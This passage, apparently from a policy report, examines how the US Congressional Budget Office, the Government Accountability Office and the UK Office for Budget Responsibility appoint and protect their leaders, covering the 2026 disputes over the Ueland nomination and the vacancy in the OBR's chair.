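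The incoming chairmen of the Budget Committees, expected to be Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia and Representative Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania, both Democrats, will vet the candidates and make a recommendation. The Speaker and President pro tempore who then make the appointment will also be Democrats, so Republicans will have no formal say in 2027. Swagel needed the approval of both parties each time. Enzi and John Yarmuth, the Democratic chairman of the House committee, announced his first appointment together, as Roll Call reported in *Swagel officially chosen for CBO director, replacing Hall* (2019). Patty Murray, the Democratic President pro tempore, and Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, made the second, according to ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel's Term as Budget Office Director*.

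It is unclear which chairman should take the lead. Enzi chose for the Senate in 2019, so the House committee is next unless the 2023 reappointment counted as its turn, in which case the Senate committee is. Two chairmen from the same party can probably settle this between themselves.

Kaine has a direct interest in the next director's work. WVTF's *Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees* (2026) reports that he hoped a reconciliation bill in 2027 would undo cuts to Medicaid, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes, and to SNAP, the main food aid programme. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most contested bills need. WVTF's *Kaine, Warner look to bigger roles on Senate budget committee* (2026) notes that Congress used it for the Affordable Care Act, the Inflation Reduction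 Act and the Trump tax cuts. The lower the estimated cost of restoring the benefits, the less money Kaine would have to find elsewhere, and he will help to choose the person responsible for that estimate. Any Budget chairman in a similar position would have the same conflict of interest, and the statute has no rule to deal with it.

The director's post was still open in late November. If Swagel leaves on 3 January, his deputy will probably run the office for a while. None of the appointments that the Congressional Research Service dates came before the new term started. The quickest, Orszag's, came 15 days into the term, while Swagel's first came more than four months in. An acting director could well be in charge when the committees begin work on Kaine's bill.

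### Why the office has lasted

A common explanation for the office's survival is that each party, when in the majority, expects to be in the minority before long and to want credible estimates of what its opponents' bills would cost. If it installs a loyalist, it loses those estimates and invites the other party to do the same later.

Swagel's tenure is good evidence for this. He had served in George W. Bush's Treasury, and a Republican senator chose him. Democrats controlled both chambers in 2021 and 2022 and could have dismissed him by a majority vote in either, but they left him in place. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) records that eight Republican members sent written questions after the House Budget Committee held an oversight hearing on the office in November 2025. The resolution to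 remove him followed in January, but he kept his job, and Congress raised the office's funding for 2026.

The Data Sharing Act also suggests that neither party thought the office served the other. It passed when Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate, so members of both parties had to agree to give the office more power over executive agencies.

Public praise is weaker evidence, because politicians are polite when they announce appointments. Still, Sheldon Whitehouse, then the Democratic chairman of the Senate committee, called Swagel "a fair arbiter when scoring bills" in the announcement from the House Budget Committee (2023). In a statement from House Budget Committee Democrats, Boyle called him a "trusted steward". Boyle was in the minority at the time, when a party has most use for an independent estimate, but he is about to be in the majority.

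The record of reappointments fits the explanation less well. Elmendorf in 2011 and Swagel in 2023 were both reappointed with the consent of the party that had not first proposed them. But control of Congress was divided in both years, so neither party could have appointed a replacement alone. Congress has filled the post 14 times, counting reappointments, and was divided for only four of them. When the Republicans won full control in the elections of 1994 and 2014, the sitting directors, Reischauer and Elmendorf, had first been appointed under Democratic majorities. Reischauer left within two months of the start of the new Congress and Elmendorf within three. If each party valued a neutral director for the reasons given, the Republicans might have been expected to keep at least one of them.

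The parties therefore seem to respect the director's term rather than the person. Each tolerates a director it did not choose until the term ends, then prefers its own candidate when it can have one. Waiting is fairly easy because the term expires within weeks of the midterms.

Other motives would produce much the same record. A majority has little need to remove a director over a score it can disregard under the Budget Committees' power over estimates. Removal would also leave the director's own deputy in charge. Members also depend on the office for routine work unrelated to the big partisan bills. Its cost estimates in early 2026 included one for a bill on the wounding of police animals and another for a bill on Burma. A leadership that wrecked the office to win one argument would slow its own members' legislation. The evidence does not distinguish these motives from a majority's concern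 that it will later be in the minority, and all of them may play a part.

The 2027 appointment will be a harder test than either of Swagel's, because the Democrats can choose whomever they like. They still have a reason for restraint, because the next term runs until January 2031. After the 2028 elections, their director may spend half the term scoring bills for a Republican Congress that can dismiss the director in a single vote.

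## The US Comptroller General and the legal limits on protected officials

Either chamber of Congress can dismiss the CBO's director in a single vote, but the Comptroller General of the United States is much harder to remove. The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit office rather than a fiscal council. GAO audits federal spending for Congress and gives legal opinions on whether the executive has spent money as Congress directed. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* puts its workforce at nearly 3,000 and its budget at more than $900 million, about twelve times the CBO's. The Supreme Court has ruled on what an official with such secure tenure may do.

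### A fifteen-year term

Since 1921, the President has nominated the Comptroller General and the Senate has voted on the nominee. The term lasts 15 years and nobody may serve a second one, so the Comptroller General has no reappointment to seek. *Legislative Branch Agency Appointments* (Brudnick 2024) explains that a 1953 law also created a separate pension that pays the final salary for life. A Comptroller General who completes the term therefore has little need to please a future employer.

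Congress can remove the Comptroller General by impeachment or, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, by joint resolution. The only grounds for removal by joint resolution are permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The resolution must pass both chambers and go to the President, whose veto Congress can override only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The statute does not authorize the President to dismiss the Comptroller General without Congress.

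Since 1980, a commission of ten members of Congress has been responsible for proposing candidates for Comptroller General. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General*, Congress designed the process to protect GAO's independence. Six seats go to congressional leaders: the Speaker, the President pro tempore, and each chamber's majority and minority leaders. The other four go to the chair and senior minority member of one oversight committee in each chamber. When different parties control the two chambers, each party has five seats. When one party controls both, it has six seats and can outvote the other.

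The law, as published on GovInfo, requires the commission that recommends candidates for Comptroller General to name at least three people, and it lets the President ask for more. It does not require commission members to interview candidates or to agree across party lines. It has no rule allowing a Comptroller General to stay in office after the term ends until a successor is appointed. If the offices of Comptroller General and deputy are both vacant, an official whom the Comptroller General has designated runs GAO, so the President cannot install an acting head.

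### The search of November 2026

Gene Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a long-serving GAO official, became acting head. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, sat on the commission and told Politico that it would be "a mistake to get somebody who's been real active in political processes" (Morley, 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*).

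The post then stayed empty for more than ten months. That was not unusual, since Dodaro had been acting head from March 2008 until the Senate confirmed him in December 2010.

After the midterm elections of November 2026, Republicans had about two months left in control of the Senate. Paul asked for candidates' names, and Democratic leaders complained that they had less than 24 hours to send any. The previous search took more than a year (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*) and included interviews with 13 applicants (FedScoop, *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'*).

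The conservative outlet RedState, citing Roll Call, reported that the commission's six Republicans sent the White House three names (*Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move*, 2026). They were Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB); Brian DeBusk, a medical equipment executive; and Roland Foster, a longtime congressional aide. President Trump nominated Ueland on 16 November. Paul had already scheduled a hearing for three days later without naming the candidate (Krawzak, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, 2026).

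The choice mattered because GAO and OMB were in a legal dispute. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved, and GAO had found 12 violations by Trump's OMB. The Comptroller General can sue to have the money released, and in 2025 the Supreme Court suggested that nobody else may have standing to bring such a case (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). Members of both parties had urged GAO to sue, but by mid-November it had not. As Comptroller General, Ueland would decide whether to sue OMB, where he used to work.

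### Whether the commission did its job

Dodaro and his predecessor, David Walker, argued in Fortune that the law requires the commission to develop a list jointly and send it to the President. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said the commission never met. RedState replied that the President has the legal power to nominate and that the statute does not explicitly require bipartisan agreement. James Lankford, a Republican senator who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure it had followed the spirit.

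RedState is right about party balance, since six members are a majority of ten and the law sets no higher threshold. The critics have a better argument that the commission never acted at all. The statute requires a commission to recommend candidates, and six members who forward names without a meeting are not clearly acting as a commission.

It would be hard to win a remedy with that argument. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that promotes better government, called the nomination an extraordinary short-circuiting of the process. But he did not think matters had reached "the lawsuit point", and he wanted the Senate to reject the nominee.

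Budget Counsel's *Comptroller General* lists three earlier uses of the commission, to select Charles Bowsher in 1981, Walker in 1998 and Dodaro in 2010. The 2010 case is the closest comparison. Democrats then held the presidency and both chambers, and therefore six of the commission's seats. The Senate also confirmed Dodaro just after midterm elections in which Republicans won the House.

 

Dodaro, however, was a career GAO official, and the Senate approved him without opposition. The law would have let Democrats appoint a partisan in 2010, so custom restrained them more than the statute did.

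### The argument over Ueland

Ueland's supporters point to his experience. He had been chief of staff to a Senate majority leader, Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee and the White House's director of legislative affairs. He told senators that his time at OMB would be useful at GAO. He graded GAO's performance "medium", citing 30 open items on its list of high-risk government programmes. He promised to report things as he saw them and to take legal advice on when to recuse himself.

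Some Republicans also think GAO needs a change. Russell Vought, the head of OMB and Ueland's boss, called GAO "hyper partisan" in September 2026, after it ruled that Trump had illegally cancelled $810 million of spending. Vought has also said GAO shouldn't exist, a view Ueland rejects. Paul said waste and fraud had worsened under the previous Comptroller General, though he blamed Congress for ignoring GAO's recommendations.

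Democrats object that Ueland would be judging his own colleagues' decisions. Peters said OMB had refused to cooperate with GAO audits while Ueland helped run the office. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) reports that Ueland had chosen not to read GAO's findings against OMB, to avoid prejudging them. In written answers he called himself "not conversant" with the legal questions and suggested that Congress or the courts should clarify them. His own office had dealt with those questions for two years, though an auditor may reasonably want to keep an open mind.

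More than 20 former inspectors general and 540 former GAO employees opposed the nomination or the way Republicans were handling it. The former GAO employees warned that if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, it can easily dismiss even GAO's strongest evidence.

Several Republicans had doubts too. John Curtis of Utah thought the nomination too partisan for such a long, independent appointment. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said he was "not a fan" and refused to let the Senate approve Ueland in a batch with other nominees.

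FedScoop reported that the committee approved Ueland by eight votes to seven on 1 December 2026, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. The full Senate had yet to vote, and Republicans were about to lose a seat to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had won an unexpired term and was due to take office in mid-December. If the Senate does not act before the new Congress begins in January, the nomination will lapse. Democrats will then have six of the commission's ten seats, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a bipartisan search. Trump would still make the nomination, so either side could prolong the vacancy.

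If the Senate confirms Ueland, the removal rules will protect him as firmly as they protected Dodaro. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) reports an argument by Bobby Kogan of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, that Democrats could remove him in 2029 if they held the presidency and both chambers. A Democratic president would sign a removal resolution, but Congress would still have to cite one of the listed grounds. Opponents could also require 60 votes under current Senate rules.

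### Bowsher v. Synar

The Comptroller General's protection from the President comes with a limit on the office's powers, which the Supreme Court set in a 1986 case about a budget estimate.

A 1985 law, usually known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its sponsors, set yearly ceilings on the federal deficit and required automatic spending cuts if the forecast deficit was too high. The directors of OMB and the CBO each estimated the deficit and the cuts needed. The Comptroller General, then Charles Bowsher, reviewed their figures and reported his own conclusions to the President, who had to order the cuts that Bowsher specified.

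In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that Congress could remove the Comptroller General, that an official answers to whoever can remove him, and that Congress may not control the execution of the laws. Bowsher was executing the law because he interpreted it and decided which cuts the President had to make. It did not matter that Congress had never removed a Comptroller General. The majority thought that grounds such as "inefficiency" were broad enough to let Congress punish almost any disagreement.

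Justice Byron White disputed the premise in his dissent. Congress could remove the Comptroller General only with the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so White thought the rule made the Comptroller General one of the most independent officials in the government. Justice Harry Blackmun, also dissenting, would have struck down Congress's unused removal power and kept the deficit law. Both objections are persuasive as accounts of how the office works in practice, but the majority's rule still stands.

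In 1987 Congress revived the automatic cuts. To keep the decisive estimate legally binding, it moved responsibility for the estimate from the Comptroller General, who has a 15-year term, to the President's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

The ruling also puts GAO's power to sue at risk. The administration already argues that GAO has no authority over the executive because it belongs to the legislative branch. The administration could add that suing is a way of executing the law. GAO could answer that it would be defending Congress's control of spending, not enforcing rules against private citizens. No court has settled the point.

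### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) largely prevents Congress from avoiding the problem by placing an agency with enforcement powers in the executive branch and forbidding the President to dismiss its head without cause.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He cited none of the listed grounds.

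On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. It held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it on his behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues in federal court, and the Court classed all these powers as executive. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld the same protection for the FTC.

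The Court did not define the outer limits of executive power. It noted that powers of an "investigative and informative nature" may merely assist Congress in making laws, and so may not be executive. That leaves room to argue that an office that only gathers data and publishes estimates could keep protection from removal. But National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies now in doubt. The board mainly investigates industrial accidents and issues recommendations, and it cannot fine companies.

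The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, may be an exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the Court upheld Fed governors' protection the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the bank's distinct historical tradition. National Law Review, however, says the Court has not definitively resolved the question. In either case, a new estimating office could not rely on a comparable history.

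Congress still has other tools, and the Congressional Research Service mentions Senate approval of appointments, procedural rules, and requirements for a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission can act. For an estimating office, fixed publication dates would probably still be allowed as a procedural rule. A supermajority requirement would be riskier, because members who disliked an estimate could block it. The Service also warns that the ruling may affect civil service protections, which matter to the analysts who produce the figures.

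### The dismissal of the Commissioner of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Department of Labor, publishes the official US employment figures. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Such revisions are routine, because some employers answer the survey late. Trump claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours.

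The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer to a four-year term by 86 votes to eight, but the law did not limit the President's power to dismiss her. Trump could therefore dismiss her without the ruling in *Slaughter*, which came almost eleven months later. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said the commissioner does not produce the numbers.

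The Bureau continued to report weak job growth after the dismissal. On 5 September, under an acting commissioner, it reported that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the Bureau, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. Career staff and senators reluctant to confirm Antoni gave the Bureau some independence in practice, but they could not reinstate McEntarfer.

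### Inside Congress or in the executive

These cases leave Congress with a choice when it designs an estimating office. It can place the office in the legislative branch and shield its head from the President, but the office cannot then enforce the law. Or it can give an executive agency power to make rules, impose penalties or sue, but the President will probably be able to dismiss the agency's leaders at will.

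Even an office inside Congress needs a carefully drafted statute. In February 2023 the White House dismissed J. Brett Blanton, the Architect of the Capitol, after an inspector general's report on misconduct. The Architect manages Congress's buildings and works for the legislative branch, but the President had appointed Blanton. Congress responded that December by giving a commission of 12 of its members the power to appoint and remove the Architect, as Brudnick describes.

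A 1998 bill, H.R. 4296, would have let the commission appoint the Comptroller General in the same way. That would prevent another nomination like Ueland's, but GAO might lose its power to sue. Brudnick notes that removing the President from an appointment may require changes to the office's powers.

Congress could also have a protected office in the legislative branch publish estimates and let an executive agency decide what to do about them. The agency would need real freedom to disagree, because a law that forced it to act on the office's estimates would create an arrangement closely resembling the one the Court struck down in 1986.

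## The UK Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain placed its fiscal council in the executive and gave a committee of MPs a veto over who leads it. The OBR started work in 2010, and the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gave it a statutory basis. It carries out its functions on behalf of the Crown, its staff are civil servants, and it is funded by the Treasury, whose budgets it assesses. George Osborne, the Chancellor who set it up, gave MPs the veto to put the office's independence beyond question, as the Treasury Committee recalled in *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

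### Appointing and dismissing its leaders

The Budget Responsibility Committee, which is in charge of the OBR's forecasts, has a chair and two other members. The Chancellor appoints all three, but only with the consent of the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry. The Chancellor must also consult the chair before choosing the other two. Each member needs "knowledge or experience likely to be relevant" to the OBR's work, and none may sit in the House of Commons. The required qualifications are vague, so most of the protection against a poor or partisan choice comes from the MPs' power to refuse consent.

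Terms last five years, and nobody can serve more than two. The Act allowed shorter first terms for some members so that the three would not all leave at once, which is what happens with the council of Italy's office. The veto is of limited help to a member who wants a second term, because MPs can reject a replacement but cannot make the Chancellor renominate that member.

The Chancellor can dismiss a member only for more than three months' absence from meetings without permission, insolvency, misconduct, breach of the terms of appointment, or being "otherwise unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. The last two grounds leave room for abuse, because the Chancellor writes the terms of appointment and could call the author of an unwelcome forecast "unfit". But the Chancellor also needs the Treasury Committee's consent to dismiss any of the three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee.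 The director of the Congressional Budget Office is protected by neither a list of grounds nor a consent requirement.

The OBR also has at least two non-executive members, whom it nominates. They monitor how it does its work and must commission an outside review of its reports at least once every five years. The Chancellor can dismiss them on the same grounds without asking MPs.

### Methods, data and money

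The OBR's main duty is to report objectively, transparently and impartially on whether the public finances are sustainable. The law bars it from considering alternatives to the government's actual policies. The Charter for Budget Responsibility, which the Treasury drafts and which also contains the fiscal rules, gives the OBR complete discretion over its methods, judgements, research programme and the content of its publications.

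That discretion entitles the OBR to refuse a minister's request, but it does not stop ministers from asking. For *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* (2016), the Treasury Committee examined emails between the Treasury and the OBR and found that the Chief Secretary, the Treasury's second most senior minister, had asked for changes to a forecast document that were not corrections of fact. Andrew Tyrie, the committee's chairman, thought it looked like a minister "trying to lean on the OBR", though he saw little or no damage in that case. The committee could assess the request because it had the emails, and a similar request made by telephone would have been much harder to judge.

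Section 9 of the 2011 Act gives the OBR a right to access, at any reasonable time, all government information that it may reasonably require for its duty. The OBR can also require anyone who holds the information to explain it or help with it, since a spreadsheet from the tax authority may be of little use without an explanation from the official who built it.

Despite its right to ask for information, the OBR has received poor information. Torsten Bell, a junior Treasury minister, told the Treasury Committee in June 2026 that there had been "very significant problems" with what the Treasury supplied about departments' spending for the spring 2024 forecast. The OBR reviewed the episode, and the government accepted all its recommendations. The Treasury must now report to the OBR every quarter on the pressures on departments' budgets, which gives the OBR some information it would not have known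 to request.

The OBR also relies on the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions for much of its detailed modelling. MPs have heard evidence that it depends on them too heavily. Jonathan Haskel, now its chair, saw little alternative when the committee questioned him in *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel CBE* (2026). Some taxes are so complicated that only a few people understand them, and a small office would otherwise have to duplicate whole departments. The OBR can apply its own judgement to a department's estimate, but it may struggle to notice an error in a model it does not run.

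The Act's protections for the OBR are weakest on funding. The Treasury "may" pay the OBR whatever it "considers appropriate", at times and on conditions the Treasury chooses. The Act sets no minimum and does not mention multi-year funding. The Treasury also decides what the OBR's members earn.

Laura van Geest, who carried out the OBR's most recent external review, warned that a government could undermine a seemingly independent institution by depriving it of resources. She recommended a rolling budget, and Haskel told MPs that he understood the Treasury had since introduced one with a three-year window. A rolling budget makes a sudden cut less likely, but because the arrangement is not in the Act, a future Chancellor could end it without changing the law.

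When asked how he would respond to a hostile budget cut, Haskel said he would first talk to the Treasury and then, if necessary, tell the committee that the OBR could not do its job with the money it had. The committee cannot restore the funding and can only make the dispute public, which would probably worry a Chancellor who needs investors to trust the forecasts.

### Why the official forecast raises the stakes

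The OBR produces the official forecast for the economy, taxes, spending and borrowing, and the Chancellor bases the Budget on it. Bell argued that this role is broader than even those of the Belgian and Dutch bureaus, because no other such body produces the full fiscal forecast behind a budget.

The main benefit of having the OBR produce the official forecast is less optimism bias, the tendency of ministers to assume that growth and tax revenue will turn out well. The drawback is that the OBR's officials have to work much more closely with government departments than those of other councils. An unwelcome judgement also does more immediate damage, because the Chancellor has no other official forecast to put in the Budget, whereas a minister in a country where the council only comments can keep using the ministry's figure.

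Small changes matter because governments have left themselves little room. The main fiscal rule requires the current budget (revenue minus day-to-day spending) to be in surplus in 2029–30, and the expected surplus is known as headroom. According to Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026), the OBR put headroom at £23.6 billion in March 2026 and £15 billion in the Budget of 28 October, after a war in the Middle East and decisions by John Healey, the new Chancellor. City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves' fiscal rules* puts the OBR's margin of forecasting error at nearly £50 billion, more than three times the October headroom.

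The rules for scoring policies can matter in the same way. The OBR includes a policy's effect on growth only if it expects the policy to change the size of the economy by at least 0.1% over five years. Haskel considered this threshold fairly low. With growth of about 1.4% a year, the economy would expand by roughly 7% over five years, 70 times the threshold. But if the OBR assessed each policy separately, a Chancellor might get no credit for ten reforms that would each add 0.05%, or 0.5% together. Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative member of the committee, raised the reverse case, in which a law's harmful provisions each fall below the threshold. Haskel agreed that the OBR should add up related measures before applying the threshold.

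### September 2022 and the 2024 Act

Section 4 of the 2011 Act requires two forecasts a year, but they did not have to coincide with the government's announcements. Kwasi Kwarteng, then Chancellor, therefore broke no law when he presented his mini-budget of tax cuts on 23 September 2022 without a new forecast. The OBR's leaders had kept their posts and its access right was intact, but the government did not commission a forecast for the statement.

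Government bond prices fell sharply, the Bank of England had to intervene, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later. No one can tell how much of the reaction was due to the missing forecast rather than the tax cuts. Haskel thought the episode had tested the OBR's independence "somewhat to destruction" but had left its constitutional position stronger, because Parliament then changed the law.

The Budget Responsibility Act 2024, often called the fiscal lock, requires an independent OBR assessment to accompany any fiscally significant measures the government announces. The Treasury must request the assessment before the announcement. If it does not, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and prepare a report as soon as it can, so a Chancellor can no longer prevent an assessment by not requesting one.

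The lock applies only to measures that together cost at least 1% of GDP in a year, or roughly £30 billion, so a Chancellor could still announce a £20 billion tax cut without triggering it. It also exempts temporary responses to emergencies. It does not prevent a government from announcing measures first and facing the OBR's report some weeks later, but doing so would be riskier than in 2022 because investors would know that an independent estimate was coming.

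### The vacancy of 2025–26

In late November 2025, outside users got access to the OBR's forecast document, which revealed key details of Chancellor Rachel Reeves's Budget speech, about an hour before she gave it. In Hansard's *OBR* (2025), James Murray, the Chief Secretary, told MPs that the OBR's own review had found "systemic issues" and called the incident the worst failure in the office's 15-year history. The reviewers had not had time for a deeper forensic examination of earlier forecasts, and Murray promised one in Hansard's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025). Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned on 1 December, the day the review came out.

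Relations with the government had already been difficult. Before the Budget, newspapers widely reported that Reeves had dropped a rise in income tax because forecasts had improved. Hughes later told a House of Lords committee that it was not "remotely true" that the OBR had changed its forecast at the last minute and prompted her change of plan, according to The Independent's *OBR has 'earned people's trust' despite budget leak, says former chairman*. The OBR's letters about the forecasts also became public, revealing how much headroom Reeves had had while preparing the Budget. Hughes said the disclosure was meant to correct a damaging impression of the office's integrity, City AM reported.

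The MPs' veto did not apply to Hughes's departure, because a member who resigns needs only to write to the Chancellor. He had an obvious reason to resign, but a government could try to force out a chair by making the job unbearable, and the veto would not prevent that.

The Treasury took more than six months to find a successor. The table gives the main dates, which come from Bell's and Haskel's evidence to the committee.

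| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Hughes resigns |
| 20 February 2026 | The Treasury advertises the post |
| End of March | Applications close |
| 8 May | Civil servants and an outside expert interview Haskel |
| 19 June | Haskel receives the offer |
| 15 July | The Treasury Committee questions Haskel |
| 16 July | The committee publishes its consent |

The OBR's two remaining members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, led it jointly, and Josephs became interim accounting officer, responsible for its spending, according to the OBR's annual report for 2025–26. They produced the March 2026 forecast on time. The 2011 Act has no holdover rule, but it provides that a vacancy does not invalidate the OBR's actions.

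John Grady, a Labour MP on the committee, argued that the OBR could not go on indefinitely without a chair, because the Act says it "is to consist of" a chair and other members, and without a chair it was not properly constituted. Steve Farrington, the Treasury's director of fiscal policy, pointed to the provision on vacancies. Both readings can be right, since a forecast can be legally valid while the government is failing to fill a post the law requires. But the Act sets no deadline for filling the post, so the Treasury's reading prevails in practice.

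Bell gave the committee few explanations. He said that the Treasury was following the normal process, that the circumstances of a first resignation were unusual and that "some things" had been happening in the world. He would not say how many people had applied or describe any plan for the MPs rejecting the Chancellor's choice. Baldwin, who was chairing, recalled that Osborne had very quickly replaced the OBR's first chair, Alan Budd.

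The MPs had previously recommended that Chancellors make nominations at least four and a half months before a member leaves, to allow time for a second nomination if the MPs reject the first. But the Treasury gave them three weeks' notice before the hearing, according to Beyond the Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026), a summary of the committee's report. Haskel had to complete a long questionnaire faster than usual.

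The Treasury could not have met the four-and-a-half-month standard after a sudden resignation, but it did control the 81 days before it advertised the post and the 119 days between the advertisement and the offer. In its consent report of 16 July, the committee complained that the Treasury could not take "a leisurely approach" and then expect MPs to speed up. It warned that a future committee would be entitled to ignore a request to do so.

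The committee of MPs found Haskel competent and independent. A productivity economist at Imperial College London, he had spent six years on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates and had often dissented. He told the MPs that he had answered the advertisement without being approached by the government, that nobody had suggested changes to his answers and that the only party he had ever joined was a local Labour party, when he was about 20. He admitted that he had less experience of the public finances than of other parts of the job.

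### What a veto is worth when the minister sets the timetable

The veto is much more useful against a dismissal than over an appointment. If a Chancellor proposes to dismiss the chair, the chair stays unless the MPs consent, so the committee can protect a sitting chair by doing nothing. It can reject a weak candidate only by prolonging a vacancy, because the post remains empty until the MPs approve someone.

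Rejecting a nominee becomes more disruptive as a Budget approaches. The Treasury must give the OBR ten weeks' notice of a Budget, so notice for the 28 October Budget was due in mid-August, about a month after Haskel's hearing. If the MPs had rejected him and the Treasury had advertised again the next day, a search as long as the first would have produced a new nominee in mid-November, after the Budget. The Treasury might have saved time by choosing a runner-up, but the MPs did not know who the other candidates were.

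The committee's threat to ignore future deadlines may have little effect. It would worry a Chancellor who wants a chair in place before the Budget, as Reeves said she did, but not one who is content to leave the OBR with two leaders and a weaker public voice. Bell's repeated assurance that the OBR could operate lawfully without a chair also reduced the pressure on the Treasury to hurry.

There is no good evidence that the Treasury delayed on purpose. Reeves had her own reasons to restore confidence in the forecasts, and busy ministers and slow recruitment could explain the timing. By late June, when the Treasury announced Haskel's nomination, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had said he would step down, as LBC's *Jonathan Haskel chosen to be next head of UK fiscal watchdog* reported. Even so, the OBR had no chair during a change of government leadership, when politicians were openly debating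 how much power it should have.

Party control also matters. In September 2026, seven of the committee's 11 members belonged to Labour, the governing party, enough to approve a partisan if they had voted together. Grady and the committee's Labour chair, Meg Hillier, showed some independence by criticising the Treasury over a delay. But doing so is easier than voting down a Chancellor's candidate, and the Labour members had no reason to reject Haskel.

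Even a rushed hearing had some value. A Chancellor who knows that MPs will question a candidate in public has a reason to avoid an embarrassing choice. Haskel also made commitments that the committee can hold him to. He said he would not raise the 0.1% threshold, and would come to the MPs if anyone cut off the OBR's money or pressed him to change a forecast, though he called going to them "the nuclear option".

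A legal deadline for nominations, or a rule letting the remaining members choose an acting chair, would address the weakness more directly. An acting chair would at least give the office a recognised head during a vacancy. A holdover rule would help when a term expires, but would not have helped in December 2025, because Hughes chose to leave.

### The argument over the OBR's influence

The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR on 12 December 2025, after Hughes resigned. Politicians had been criticising the office for some time. Louise Haigh, a former Labour minister, called it an "unelected institution dictating the limits of government ambition". Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, suggested he might scrap it, while the Conservatives promised to protect it.

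Bobby Dean, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, worried that the OBR's methods steer policy without its officials intending it. Savings from a spending cut are fairly easy to estimate and appear within the five-year forecast, but an investment in research may take eight years to pay off, and a small reform may fall below the scoring threshold. A Chancellor short of headroom therefore has a reason to choose the cut. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, similarly complained about the prominence of a single precise number, to which the Chancellor is expected to respond every six months.

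The government is legally free to reject the OBR's forecast, as Bell and Haskel both stressed. John Glen, a Conservative MP and former Treasury minister, thought that this had become virtually impossible in practice. The market reaction to the September 2022 mini-budget, which was published without an OBR forecast, lends his view some support. A Chancellor who substituted a more optimistic forecast would have to persuade investors who remember that episode.

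The committee rejected calls for fundamental reform in findings published on 23 September 2026. Its summary, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), said that such calls often come from a desire to spend more and are a poor substitute for a coherent economic policy. Hillier argued that the forecasts have become so important because Chancellors choose to operate on "razor-thin margins", not because of "overreach by the OBR". The Lords committee had reached a similar view in *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*, which described the OBR as a referee that checks compliance with rules the government has set for itself and urged governments to keep much larger buffers.

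This answers the claim that the OBR has taken power from ministers. If the government had £60 billion of headroom, few people would care about a £5 billion change in the forecast. It is also odd to attack the OBR in the hope of getting more optimistic numbers. Jim Dickson, a Labour member of the committee, noted that its recent growth forecasts had been higher than those of the Bank of England, the IMF and the OECD. A government that abolished the OBR and used one of those forecasts instead could have had less money to spend.

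Larger buffers would answer Dean less completely. They would make the scoring rules less decisive but would not give long-term investments any more credit. The committee therefore recommended an additional ten-year forecast, an idea that Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, supported. The five-year forecast would still determine whether the government was meeting its rules, so a Chancellor could show an investment's later benefits but could not count them towards meeting those rules.

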